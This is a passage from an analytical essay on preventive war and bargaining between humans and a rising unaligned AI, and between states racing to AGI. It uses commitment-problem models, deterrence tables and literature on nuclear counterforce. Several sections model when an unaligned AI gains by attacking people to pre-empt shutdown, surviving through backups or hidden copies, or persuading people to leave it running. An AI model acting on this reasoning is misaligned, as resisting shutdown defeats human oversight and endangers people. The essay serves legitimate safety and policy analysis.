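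They prefer these rights to a right not to be switched off. Such a right mostly transfers value from people to AI, whereas trade creates value for both. People also could not credibly promise to keep respecting it as AI became more capable.

But trade prevents war only if it is worth enough. Suppose trade adds a fraction *g* to everything at stake, and war would end that trade. At month 24 the rising side can still win 0.64 by force, so it must receive at least that much, which leaves its rival at most 0.36 + *g*. The rival could win 0.64 by attacking at month 0, so *g* must be at least 0.28, meaning trade must make the total at least 28% larger.

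Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, trade could remain worthwhile even if AI were better than people at every job. An AI with limited time and computing power gains by leaving its less valuable tasks, such as maintaining server farms, to people. This means trade can be worth something, but not necessarily 28% of the total. If people contribute a fixed amount while total resources grow 64-fold, as in the deposit example, a contribution worth 28% of the total at month 0 is worth less than half a percent at month 24.

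Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation ends once an AI can win a war with almost no losses and has no use for human work. They also accept that it could end earlier if keeping people alive used energy that the AI needed. They think only an extremely powerful AI would have no reason to trade, and that a more capable AI might end energy shortages, for instance by building fusion reactors. Both may be true, but an AI that has some reason to trade can still have a stronger reason to take everything.

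Salib and Goldstein still argue for granting rights, because a moderately powerful AI without them would attack at the first good opportunity, so the rights can at worst delay a war. A delay can do great harm if the AI is growing as fast as in the running example. They recognise this danger and suggest giving AIs duties as well as rights. The law could forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and could require them to report how they use computing power. An AI that broke these rules might lose money or its right to trade.

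These duties amount to a limit on growth, enforced by fines. Like a deposit, fines are a weak deterrent to an AI that will soon be able to take what it wants. The human side would have to discover violations while it was still strong enough to act.

Other proposals would pay unaligned AIs directly. *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025) considers offering early AIs a reward for cooperating, for example by admitting that they are unaligned. An AI with a 1% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of everything can expect to get 0.8% of everything by fighting, so a promise of 1% should satisfy it if it is risk-neutral and sure that people will pay. If it thinks people are only 10% likely to pay, they have to promise at least 8%. An extremely risk-averse AI, like the one in Forethought's example, might accept a few hundred dollars.

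By the time payment is due, the AI may be obsolete and unable to complain. People would still have some reason to pay, because later AIs would learn how people had treated earlier ones. That reason disappears if people no longer need to make deals with any AI. Paying in advance avoids the problem of trust, but it gives the AI resources it could use to fight.

### Which remedies suit which side?

If the human side is rising, its greatest advantage is that its courts can hold individual people and companies to their promises. A company that owes an AI money cannot simply decide not to pay. Legal rights and paid deals therefore work best here, especially with an AI that wants little. They are much less useful for a promise by humanity as a whole, because no court can enforce it. Opening aligned models to inspection would help only a little, since their owners could retrain them the next day.

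Limits on strength would reassure a declining AI more than a human promise would, but people want computing power for other uses besides defence. Chadefaux shows that bargaining over such things can fail if the rising side cares less about the future than its rival, because it will not make large concessions now to secure peace later. He suggests that a rising democracy and a declining autocracy might be the most dangerous pair, though nobody can measure their patience well. Elected governments facing a patient AI could have the same problem.

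If the unaligned AI is rising, rights and payments become less effective as it outgrows the people who offer them, and people become less able to inspect it. Limits on strength are more promising because they do not depend on the AI's goals. The human side may also control the AI's chips at first, which would make an early agreement much easier to enforce than a late one. The AI could have reason to accept a limit of 45%, which would give it at least 0.36, compared with 0.16 from a war at month 0. But if the limit applied only to the AI while the human side kept growing, the AI would become the declining side and need a promise from people.

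## Can deterrence last while the balance keeps shifting?

Two rivals can stay at peace without trusting each other's promises if each would lose more by attacking than it could win. The United States and the Soviet Union lived this way for decades. But growth increases what the rising side could win by force, so a threat that deters it today may be too weak in two years.

### When deterrence fails

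A simple condition shows how long a threat keeps working, though it is only an illustration and does not come from Fearon or Powell. Besides *p*, the rising side's chance of winning, and *d*, the fraction of everything that a war destroys, it uses *K*, the harm that the rising side expects from its rival's retaliation, as a share of everything. If retaliation has a 50% chance of happening and would do the rising side 0.6 of harm, *K* is 0.3.

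- The rising side attacks once ***p*(1 − *d*) − *K*** exceeds its present share.

In the running example, *d* is 0.2 and the rising side starts with a share of 0.2. Suppose it keeps this share while its strength continues to grow, including after month 24.

| Expected harm from retaliation (*K*) | Rising side attacks when its chance of winning exceeds | Deterrence fails after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2½ months |
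| 0.3 | 62.5% | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 2.4 years |
| 0.6 or more | – | Never |

A *K* of 0.6 deters an attack indefinitely because even a side certain to win would gain only 0.6, which is the 0.8 that survives the war minus the 0.2 it already has. Any smaller *K* only delays the attack.

The table also assumes that *K* stays constant as the rising side grows. If *K* instead starts at 0.6 and shrinks in proportion to the declining side's share of resources, deterrence fails after 16 months. Deterrence can survive unequal growth without a new division of resources only if the threat behind it does not depend on relative strength.

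Renegotiation can also save deterrence. With *K* at 0.3, the rising side would settle for 34% at month 24 and would never insist on more than 50%, compared with 64% at month 24 and eventually 80% if it had no fear of retaliation.

Retaliation can therefore take the place of a promise. If the rising side's chance of winning levels off at 80%, a permanent *K* of 0.28 would keep a very patient declining side at peace as effectively as a binding promise of 0.28, because it would reduce what the rising side could insist on from 0.64 to 0.36. If the rising side would eventually be certain to win, *K* would have to be 0.44. Both figures assume that the declining side keeps everything else that peace saves.

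Harm counts towards *K* only if a side can avoid it by holding back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. The AGI might escape control and ruin them both. Each would suffer the same ruin if the other deployed first, so the size of the catastrophe cancels out when a rival compares deploying with waiting, and it deters neither. Nuclear retaliation does count towards *K*, because a state can avoid provoking it by not attacking.

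Tan's result depends on each side taking the other's deployment for granted. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the race has not yet begun. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

### Attacking before deterrence fails

A declining side that can foresee the end of deterrence has a reason to attack before then. Suppose *K* is 0.3 and the two sides never renegotiate, so the rising side will attack in month 16. By then the declining side will have a 37.5% chance of winning and can expect 0.30 of everything from the war. If it attacks at month 0, it can expect 0.64. Only a very impatient side would wait in order to keep its 0.80 for another 16 months. The declining side attacks at once if it values next year more than about 43% as much as this year.

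The rising side can work this out too. It would rather fight later, when it is stronger. But if striking first is an advantage and it expects an attack next month, it may do better to attack this month, even though its rival's threat would otherwise still deter it. The declining side can anticipate that as well, so the expected date of the war keeps getting earlier.

The declining side has less reason to attack now if deterrence will take longer to fail, but it may still attack. Suppose deterrence would last ten years, after which the rising side would be certain to win. The declining side would attack immediately only if it valued next year more than about 85% as much as this year.

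The rising side's ability to retaliate can prevent the early war. If retaliation for an attack at month 0 would inflict a loss of 0.34 or more on the declining side, even a perfectly patient declining side would gain nothing by attacking then instead of waiting for month 16. But the war in month 16 would still happen unless the two sides had agreed on a new division.

Real rivals would not know the date, so they might have no clear point from which to reason backwards. But fear of an unknown date could itself be dangerous. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a state might attack because it believed its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if that belief was wrong. Nuclear powers that fear for their weapons may also move closer to hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously, according to *Against racing to AGI*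 (2025).

### Paying for deterrence

Even when deterrence works, it can take so many resources that both sides would prefer war. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war, one that requires no shift in power. Suppose two equally strong and very patient sides each hold half of everything, and a war would destroy 20% of the total. If each has to spend 12% of the total on forces that deter the other, each has 38% left. War gives each an even chance of winning the surviving 80%, and the winner no longer needs to arm, so war is worth 40% to each side and both would rather fight. If each had to spend only 8%, peace would be worth 42% and neither would attack.

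More generally, at least one side prefers war once the two sides' combined spending on deterrence exceeds what a war would destroy. Any advantage from attacking lowers this threshold.

Powell's example is a letter President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States would have to be ready at any instant to do more damage to the Soviet Union than it could do in return. He expected this to deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying for it indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He thought the United States might then have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose.

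The United States instead kept paying for deterrence for decades. Eisenhower seems to have overestimated how hard this would be, but his reasoning was sound. A side that expects to guard against a dangerous rival forever should compare a war with everything it will spend on deterrence, not with one year's spending.

A declining side may also have to spend a growing share of its resources to maintain its threat. Suppose it can hold *K* constant only by spending an amount equal to 5% of its rival's resources. In the running example, this takes about 1% of its own resources at month 0, 20% at month 24 and 80% at month 36. Soon afterwards, the required spending would exceed its total resources. Whether a threat lasts therefore depends on how much the weaker side must spend to offset each dollar the stronger side spends.

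### Could AI cancel nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear weapons come closest to a threat that does not shrink as a rival grows. Fearon (2025), in the same collection, argues that advanced AI is unlikely to change this. He says nuclear weapons transformed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite safe from invasion. If Fearon is right, *K* hardly depends on anyone's share of resources, and AI could make one country many times richer and still leave it unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

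To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons or intercept those that survived. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same moment. This involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. If a strike took a thousand independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37%.

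Better missile defence would encourage rivals to deliver weapons in other ways, such as smuggling them into the country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

Many countermeasures are cheap. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written about AI and nuclear deterrence, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state can hide mobile launchers under netting or build decoys. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy accepts that a temporary weakness could appear. The American navy was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

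In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) agrees that nuclear deterrence would hold and thinks preventive war over AGI is unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

The opposing case rests mainly on cost. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a rival can afford to overwhelm a defence. AI that did most of the design and testing might cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for each missile. The leading country might also be able to afford fleets of radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes and underwater drones to follow the submarines.

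In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once a country has a large enough lead in AI. The plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in space. The United States now has 44, all on the ground, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target.

Pimpale expects the necessary AI in the mid-2030s, but it may arrive sooner. The forecast assumed that AI would manage tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. METR's latest figure is already 27 hours, or more than three working days, although this is at 50% reliability and Pimpale used 80%.

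Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent AI could locate a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib discuss this claim in Lawfare and are unsure whether it is right.

A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, considers a disarming strike too uncertain to be tempting and is more concerned with how quickly AI could advance weapons. Earlier weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt, but AI might compress decades of military research into a few years. Nuclear weapons would then mainly give a weaker state time to develop its own AI. On this view, China could probably keep its deterrent, but Russia might not.

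The post also describes how the leading state could exploit its advantage without striking first or provoking retaliation, by making a series of demands that are each too small to be worth a nuclear war. A large *K* helps against this only if the threat to retaliate is believable even for small losses.

Fearon's argument is convincing about a sudden strike that has to work the first time but less reassuring about gradual erosion, and Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces in their present form. If *K* fell steadily from 0.6 to zero over two years, the rising side in the running example would attack after 14 months, or after 21 months if the fall took five years. Both calculations leave out countermeasures, which are the main point of disagreement. Fearon expects weapons to remain easier to hide than to find, and Pimpale expects AI to reverse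 this.

All these arguments concern governments, and Fearon says he has no considered view about AIs that threaten security as agents in their own right. An unaligned AI might have less to fear from retaliation than a government does. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that AIs could restore themselves from backups after a war, and that an AI might accept losing 99% of its side if its enemy lost everything. That strategy works only if the surviving 1% can rebuild.

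An AI may also treat risk differently from a human leader. Suppose retaliation has a 10% chance of succeeding, and the attacker would lose 80% of everything if it did. Few presidents would accept that risk. For a risk-neutral AI, however, *K* is only 0.08, so in the running example the AI would attack after about seven months.

The human side might face a much larger *K* if it were rising. Fearon expects advanced AI to make biological weapons easier for individuals and small groups to build. An unaligned AI with few resources could then threaten harm far out of proportion to its size, and people can't be restored from backups. The threat of retaliation may therefore restrain a growing human side for longer than it would restrain a growing AI.

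### Would one AI survive, or several?

Deterrence between AIs also requires more than one of them to survive long enough to threaten the others. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one AI or several will survive. In their basic model of two AGIs, the first to finish its development prepares an attack and the second prepares a defence.

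- The first AGI eliminates the second if **attack time < lag + defence time**.

The lag is how far the second AGI's development is behind the first's. How long development takes makes no difference, because in the model it takes equally long for both.

The probability of a single survivor can take almost any value, depending on the lag and on how long an attack and a defence take. In one example, the lag is probably months, an attack takes days and a defence takes about half as long, so the chance of a single survivor is at least 92%. In another, the average lag is 15 units of time, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the chance is about 0.3%.

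Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards expecting a single survivor because they think attack is easier than defence in cyberspace, at least when both sides invest little. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defender has missed. Heavy investment may favour the defender, who can eventually find and repair most of the flaws.

Scarce resources could help a second AGI survive. Suppose the first AGI needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and the second starts 51 days later and needs 50 days to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds by one day. If a shortage of chips makes both preparations take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days, but the defence is ready on day 126 (51 + 75).

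These results rely on strong assumptions. The first AGI always attacks, the second always defends, and each knows its role. A defence always holds if it is finished and always fails otherwise. There is only one round, neither AGI knows the other's decision, and they cannot bargain.

Some assumptions can be relaxed. If AGIs weigh the consequences before they act, the penalty for a failed attack matters and plays the same role as *K*. An AGI that would lose nothing by failing has no reason to hold back, however small its chance of success. An AGI that is unsure whether it is ahead is more likely to defend, because its attack may fail and a rival may already be preparing to attack.

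A larger number of rivals also helps the defence, since an attacker that wants sole control must defeat all of them. An attacker with an independent 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals would have only a 33% chance of defeating all five. Its chance would be much better if the five shared a flaw, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a more varied population of AIs is more likely to have several survivors.

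The model's assumption of a single round matters most when growth is unequal, because a defence that held once may not hold against a rival that has since quadrupled its strength. The model therefore shows whether two AGIs survive their first encounter, but not whether they can coexist for years.

The model could describe a contest between an aligned and an unaligned AI. If safety work puts the aligned AI three months behind, the unaligned AI wins whenever it can prepare an attack in less than three months plus the time the aligned AI needs to prepare its defence. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not think the model suits a conflict between AGI and people, because humans have no development lag in this sense and disempowering them would probably look more like an ordinary war than a cyberattack.

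Comparing how long each side's preparations would take is still useful for thinking about nuclear retaliation. Pimpale puts the American lead in AI over China at about seven months. If the United States needed two years to build a disarming force, and China could start comparable work seven months later, China would keep its deterrent as long as its countermeasures took less than 17 months. Netting and decoys could easily be ready by then, but new submarines probably could not. Pimpale thinks one country's lead may grow, which would leave the other less time.

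In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks several coexisting AIs are more likely than one, partly because intelligence has diminishing returns, physical limits constrain hardware expansion, and the gaps between competitors are small. If those gaps stay small, an attacker has little time before its rivals can defend themselves.

Several survivors may also be better for people than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single survivor would then have a 10% chance of being aligned, while about a tenth of a large population of survivors would be aligned and could form alliances to protect people. This advantage disappears if the survivors keep fighting, because people could die in wars between AIs that had no particular wish to harm them.

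## Should the side that expects to decline strike first?

A promise or a threat of retaliation may not hold while one side keeps outgrowing the other, so the declining side may have to decide whether to fight while its odds are still good. In Fearon's and Powell's models, the decline is certain and both sides know how large it will be. Real leaders would have only a forecast, and their decision should depend on how much they trust it.

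### How likely must the decline be?

In the running example, a very patient declining side can expect 0.64 of everything if it attacks at month 0. By waiting, it keeps its 0.80 if the feared decline never comes, and at most 0.36 if it does.

- Let *S* be what the side keeps if there is no decline, *W* what it can expect from an attack, and *D* what a decline would leave it.
- Attacking is worth more if the chance of decline is above **(*S* − *W*)/(*S* − *D*)**.
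- With these numbers the threshold is 0.16/0.44, or about **36%**.

This rule is an illustration and does not come from the published models. It gives the same figure as the earlier example of a hidden build-up because the possible outcomes are the same.

If war would destroy 40% of everything, an attack is worth only 0.48, while the best peace after a full decline is worth 0.52. The declining side should therefore stay at peace even if it is sure to decline. But a rising side that bargained harder could leave its rival with only what the rival would get from a war at month 24, and an unaligned AI might leave people nothing.

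| What the declining side gets after a full decline | Threshold if war destroys 20% | Threshold if war destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The best peace (0.36 or 0.52) | 36% | Never attack |
| The worst peace it would accept (0.16 or 0.12) | 25% | 47% |
| Nothing | 20% | 40% |

Most importantly, the 36% figure leaves out the possibility of extinction. Even the bottom row of the table may understate how bad this would be, because most people would consider extinction far worse than owning nothing. But losing a war against an unaligned AI could also mean extinction. A side that cared only about survival and had an 80% chance of winning should attack if it thinks a fatal decline is more than 20% likely, however bad extinction would be. The threshold is higher if the war might also kill the winners.

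### Why attack now?

The main argument for attacking early is that an attack is worth less the longer the side waits. In the running example, an attack is worth 0.64 at month 0, 0.53 at month 6 and 0.40 at month 12. After about 14 months it is worth less than 0.36, so a side that expects the best possible peace would rather accept its decline than fight.

The decline might also be permanent. A state that falls behind can hope that its rival will stumble or that other states will unite against that rival. Nobody could count on either against an AI with a decisive advantage. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that people would have a chance to stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. They add that people and AI could then both have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate.

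### Why wait?

Waiting gives the declining side time to find out whether it is really declining. Suppose it will know for certain at month 6. If the decline is real, it can attack then and expect 0.53 instead of being left with 0.36. It should therefore attack at month 0 only if it thinks the decline is more than 60% likely. If it won't know until month 12, the threshold falls to 40%. Good information is very useful to an unsure side if it arrives soon, but has no value for this decision after month 14.

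Whether AI would allow such a delay is disputed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry neglect safety and security. For preventive war, openness seems to matter more than speed. In a fast race with little information, the declining side would have neither the time nor the evidence to change its mind.

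In Tan's model of racing to deploy AGI, if the winner takes nearly everything, each rival may deploy early even when it expects the result to be bad overall, because it could lose by waiting. The same pressure would affect a side deciding whether to attack.

The declining side may also be wrong about its chance of winning. If its chance is really 60% rather than 80%, an attack is worth 0.48 and the threshold rises from 36% to 73%. Overconfidence makes the threshold seem lower. People who were certain of winning, as Goldstein fears some might be, would value an attack at 0.80, the same as peace without any decline, so the slightest suspicion would seem to justify attacking.

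A war could also spread if the AI under attack runs in several countries and one of them sees the attack as an attack on itself. A 10% chance of a wider war that destroyed half of what the attacker would otherwise keep would raise the threshold to 44%. Victory might not last either, though the calculation treats it as permanent. An AI could have hidden copies, and the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites show how hard it can be to know what has survived.

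A side could also attack because it fears being attacked. Suppose a rival holds 20% and is not growing, and striking first adds 4 percentage points to either side's chance of winning. The rival gets 0.20 from peace, about 0.19 if it strikes first and about 0.13 if it is struck first. It therefore prefers peace, but it would attack if it thought its neighbour had more than about an 11% chance of attacking. The chance could easily be higher than that if the neighbour is known to act on forecasts alone.

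New options may also appear, such as researchers learning to inspect an AI's goals or the human side's own AI catching up. Frelinger and Mueller recommend preparing for this by keeping as many long-term options open as possible and focusing on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that most measures to protect data centres and models give a state little new ability to attack anyone, so they need not alarm a rival. This applies less to an unaligned AI, because making itself harder to damage would also make it harder to switch off.

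### How likely is such a war between states?

Most analysis of preventive war over AI concerns the United States and China, and its conclusions differ. In the most careful study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

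This difference makes sense because a country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and probably has military advantages that make an attack less dangerous. A country that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology that might disappoint. Schub similarly found that dominant states were the most likely to fight over nuclear programmes in weak states.

According to the study, the danger depends on the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much it would cost, and whether leaders think a conflict is coming anyway. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, highlights its finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, countries that are behind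 can expect to catch up. Burdette and Demelash suggest spreading AI development over many protected data centres, so that no single attack could stop it.

According to Clark, advisers who convince government leaders that AI will be extremely powerful might make them more willing to attack. Rendall and colleagues write that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control of AI.

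Rendall and colleagues share the doubts of MAIM's critics about attacking the AI projects of a nuclear-armed rival. But they think a country might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry that an AI race could turn the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war.

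In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) see much more danger. The usual argument for racing is that the first country with superintelligence will dominate all others. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true and governments know it, a country should see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might risk a limited attack to stop it. In one set of war games they cite, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

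They describe three conditions under which a country could race without much risk of attack, and find none of them reassuring:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat them.
- It might keep the project secret. But rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

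Spying could also prevent an attack, since a country that can steal its rival's models does not have to fall behind. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow closely, let the United States make the breakthroughs and concentrate on using them better. The leader would then avoid a war but lose most of its lead, and Katzke and Futerman count that loss as another reason not to race.

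One analysis concludes that the two countries would do better to cooperate, and illustrates this with a game. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, and a race between them is worth 1 to each. If only one country races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. This threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. If that were only 3, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

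The whole argument also depends on superintelligence bringing military dominance, which Katzke and Futerman assume in order to criticise the case for racing. Fearon rejects that assumption for countries with well-protected nuclear weapons. He guesses that a planned first strike is unlikely even if leaders come to believe their chances have improved. He worries more that two countries in a severe crisis would each fear that the other was about to strike.

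The commitment problem is the best reason to think the risk of preventive war is still significant, since a country with a decisive advantage could break any promise it made earlier. This is true even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants, so *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the dangers that solving alignment would not remove.

A deliberate war between nuclear powers seems unlikely for as long as leaders doubt that a decisive advantage is possible.

 

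### Would a preventive attack be lawful or just?

The United Nations Charter lets states use force in "individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a preemptive attack on an enemy that is about to strike, but they agree that preventive war is illegal, as McMahan explains in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*.

It is harder to say whether striking first is always wrong. McMahan points out that all defence is preventive in a sense, because nobody can defend themselves against harm that has already happened. He imagines a patient who will soon be temporarily paralysed and has overwhelming evidence that an enemy plans to kill him then. The police do not believe him, and he has nowhere else to go. Killing the enemy first seems justified, even though no attack is imminent. On this view, imminence matters mainly as evidence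 that harm is very likely.

The 36% threshold falls far short of that kind of evidence. If a state attacked whenever it thought decline was just over 36% likely, and its estimates were accurate, almost two-thirds of its wars would be against rivals that were never going to overtake it. Most of the wars would be unnecessary, even though each attack might serve the state's interests.

McMahan also asks what the target has done to deserve an attack. Even if the only purpose of prison were to protect the public, most people would think it unjust to imprison someone who had committed no offence. The law punishes conspiracy, but a conspirator has at least begun to prepare a crime. An AI that secretly copied itself to outside computers might be comparable to a conspirator, but not one that had merely become more capable. McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely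 is in practice.

A general rule that allowed preventive war could also be abused. McMahan cites the philosopher Michael Walzer's warning that states would start wars they wrongly believed, or falsely claimed, to be necessary. Luban (2016, first published 2004) judges such rules by their consequences and rejects a general permission for a similar reason. He accepts a narrow exception for rogue states, but not for threats whose severity does not depend on the target's deliberate actions, because that would justify too many wars.

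Luban's restriction would rule out many attacks over AI. A company that improves its products is not preparing a war, even if the balance of power shifts as a result. The restriction would also protect people, since an unaligned AI could not justify attacking them merely because their own AI was improving.

Lango doubts that a state acting alone could meet the standards of a just war, and discusses a proposal by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane to give such decisions to an international institution. Other countries might trust the institution's judgement more than a single state's, but it would have to decide within months if AI advanced as fast as in the running example.

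### Is switching off an AI an act of war?

The UN Charter governs force between states, and an AI is not a state, so the legality of shutting one down depends mostly on where its computers are. A company that deletes a model from its own servers is controlling a product. A government could use ordinary law to order a data centre on its own territory to shut down. If it bombed a data centre in another country without that country's permission, it would be using force against that country, whatever software was running there.

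A government may not know which situation it is in. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, because the international response depended on it. A government that blamed another country for the AI's attack could start a war with the wrong opponent.

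Early control also risks and destroys much less than war. Suppose an AI holds 1% of everything, switching it off has a 99% chance of working, and doing so destroys 1% of everything, including the AI's useful work. If a later decline would leave people with 36% of everything, they should switch the AI off even if they think that decline is only about 1.6% likely. The threshold is so low because they have little to lose by switching it off. Rendall and colleagues warn that this option may not last, since a superintelligent AI could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running.

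### The choice for an unaligned AI

To the AI, a shutdown amounts to an attack even if the law doesn't treat it as one. Suppose the AI holds 20% of everything, has a 20% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what it values, and would be left with nothing after a shutdown. Attacking is worth 0.16 and undisturbed peace is worth 0.20, so it should attack if it thinks a shutdown is more than 20% likely. A weaker AI has the same threshold as long as its share matches its chance of winning, because it also has less to lose. If war would destroy only 5%, the threshold falls to 5%.

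People can raise that threshold by making a shutdown less final. If they stored the AI and it expected to keep half of what it had, it would attack only if it thought a shutdown was more than 40% likely. The AI would have to believe that people would do this, and even above 40% it might prefer to wait if its odds were improving.

An AI that knows people will switch it off on slight suspicion has more reason to attack first. Acting on slight suspicion is safest when a shutdown works too quickly for the AI to respond. Once the AI can fight back, people need much stronger evidence before they act.
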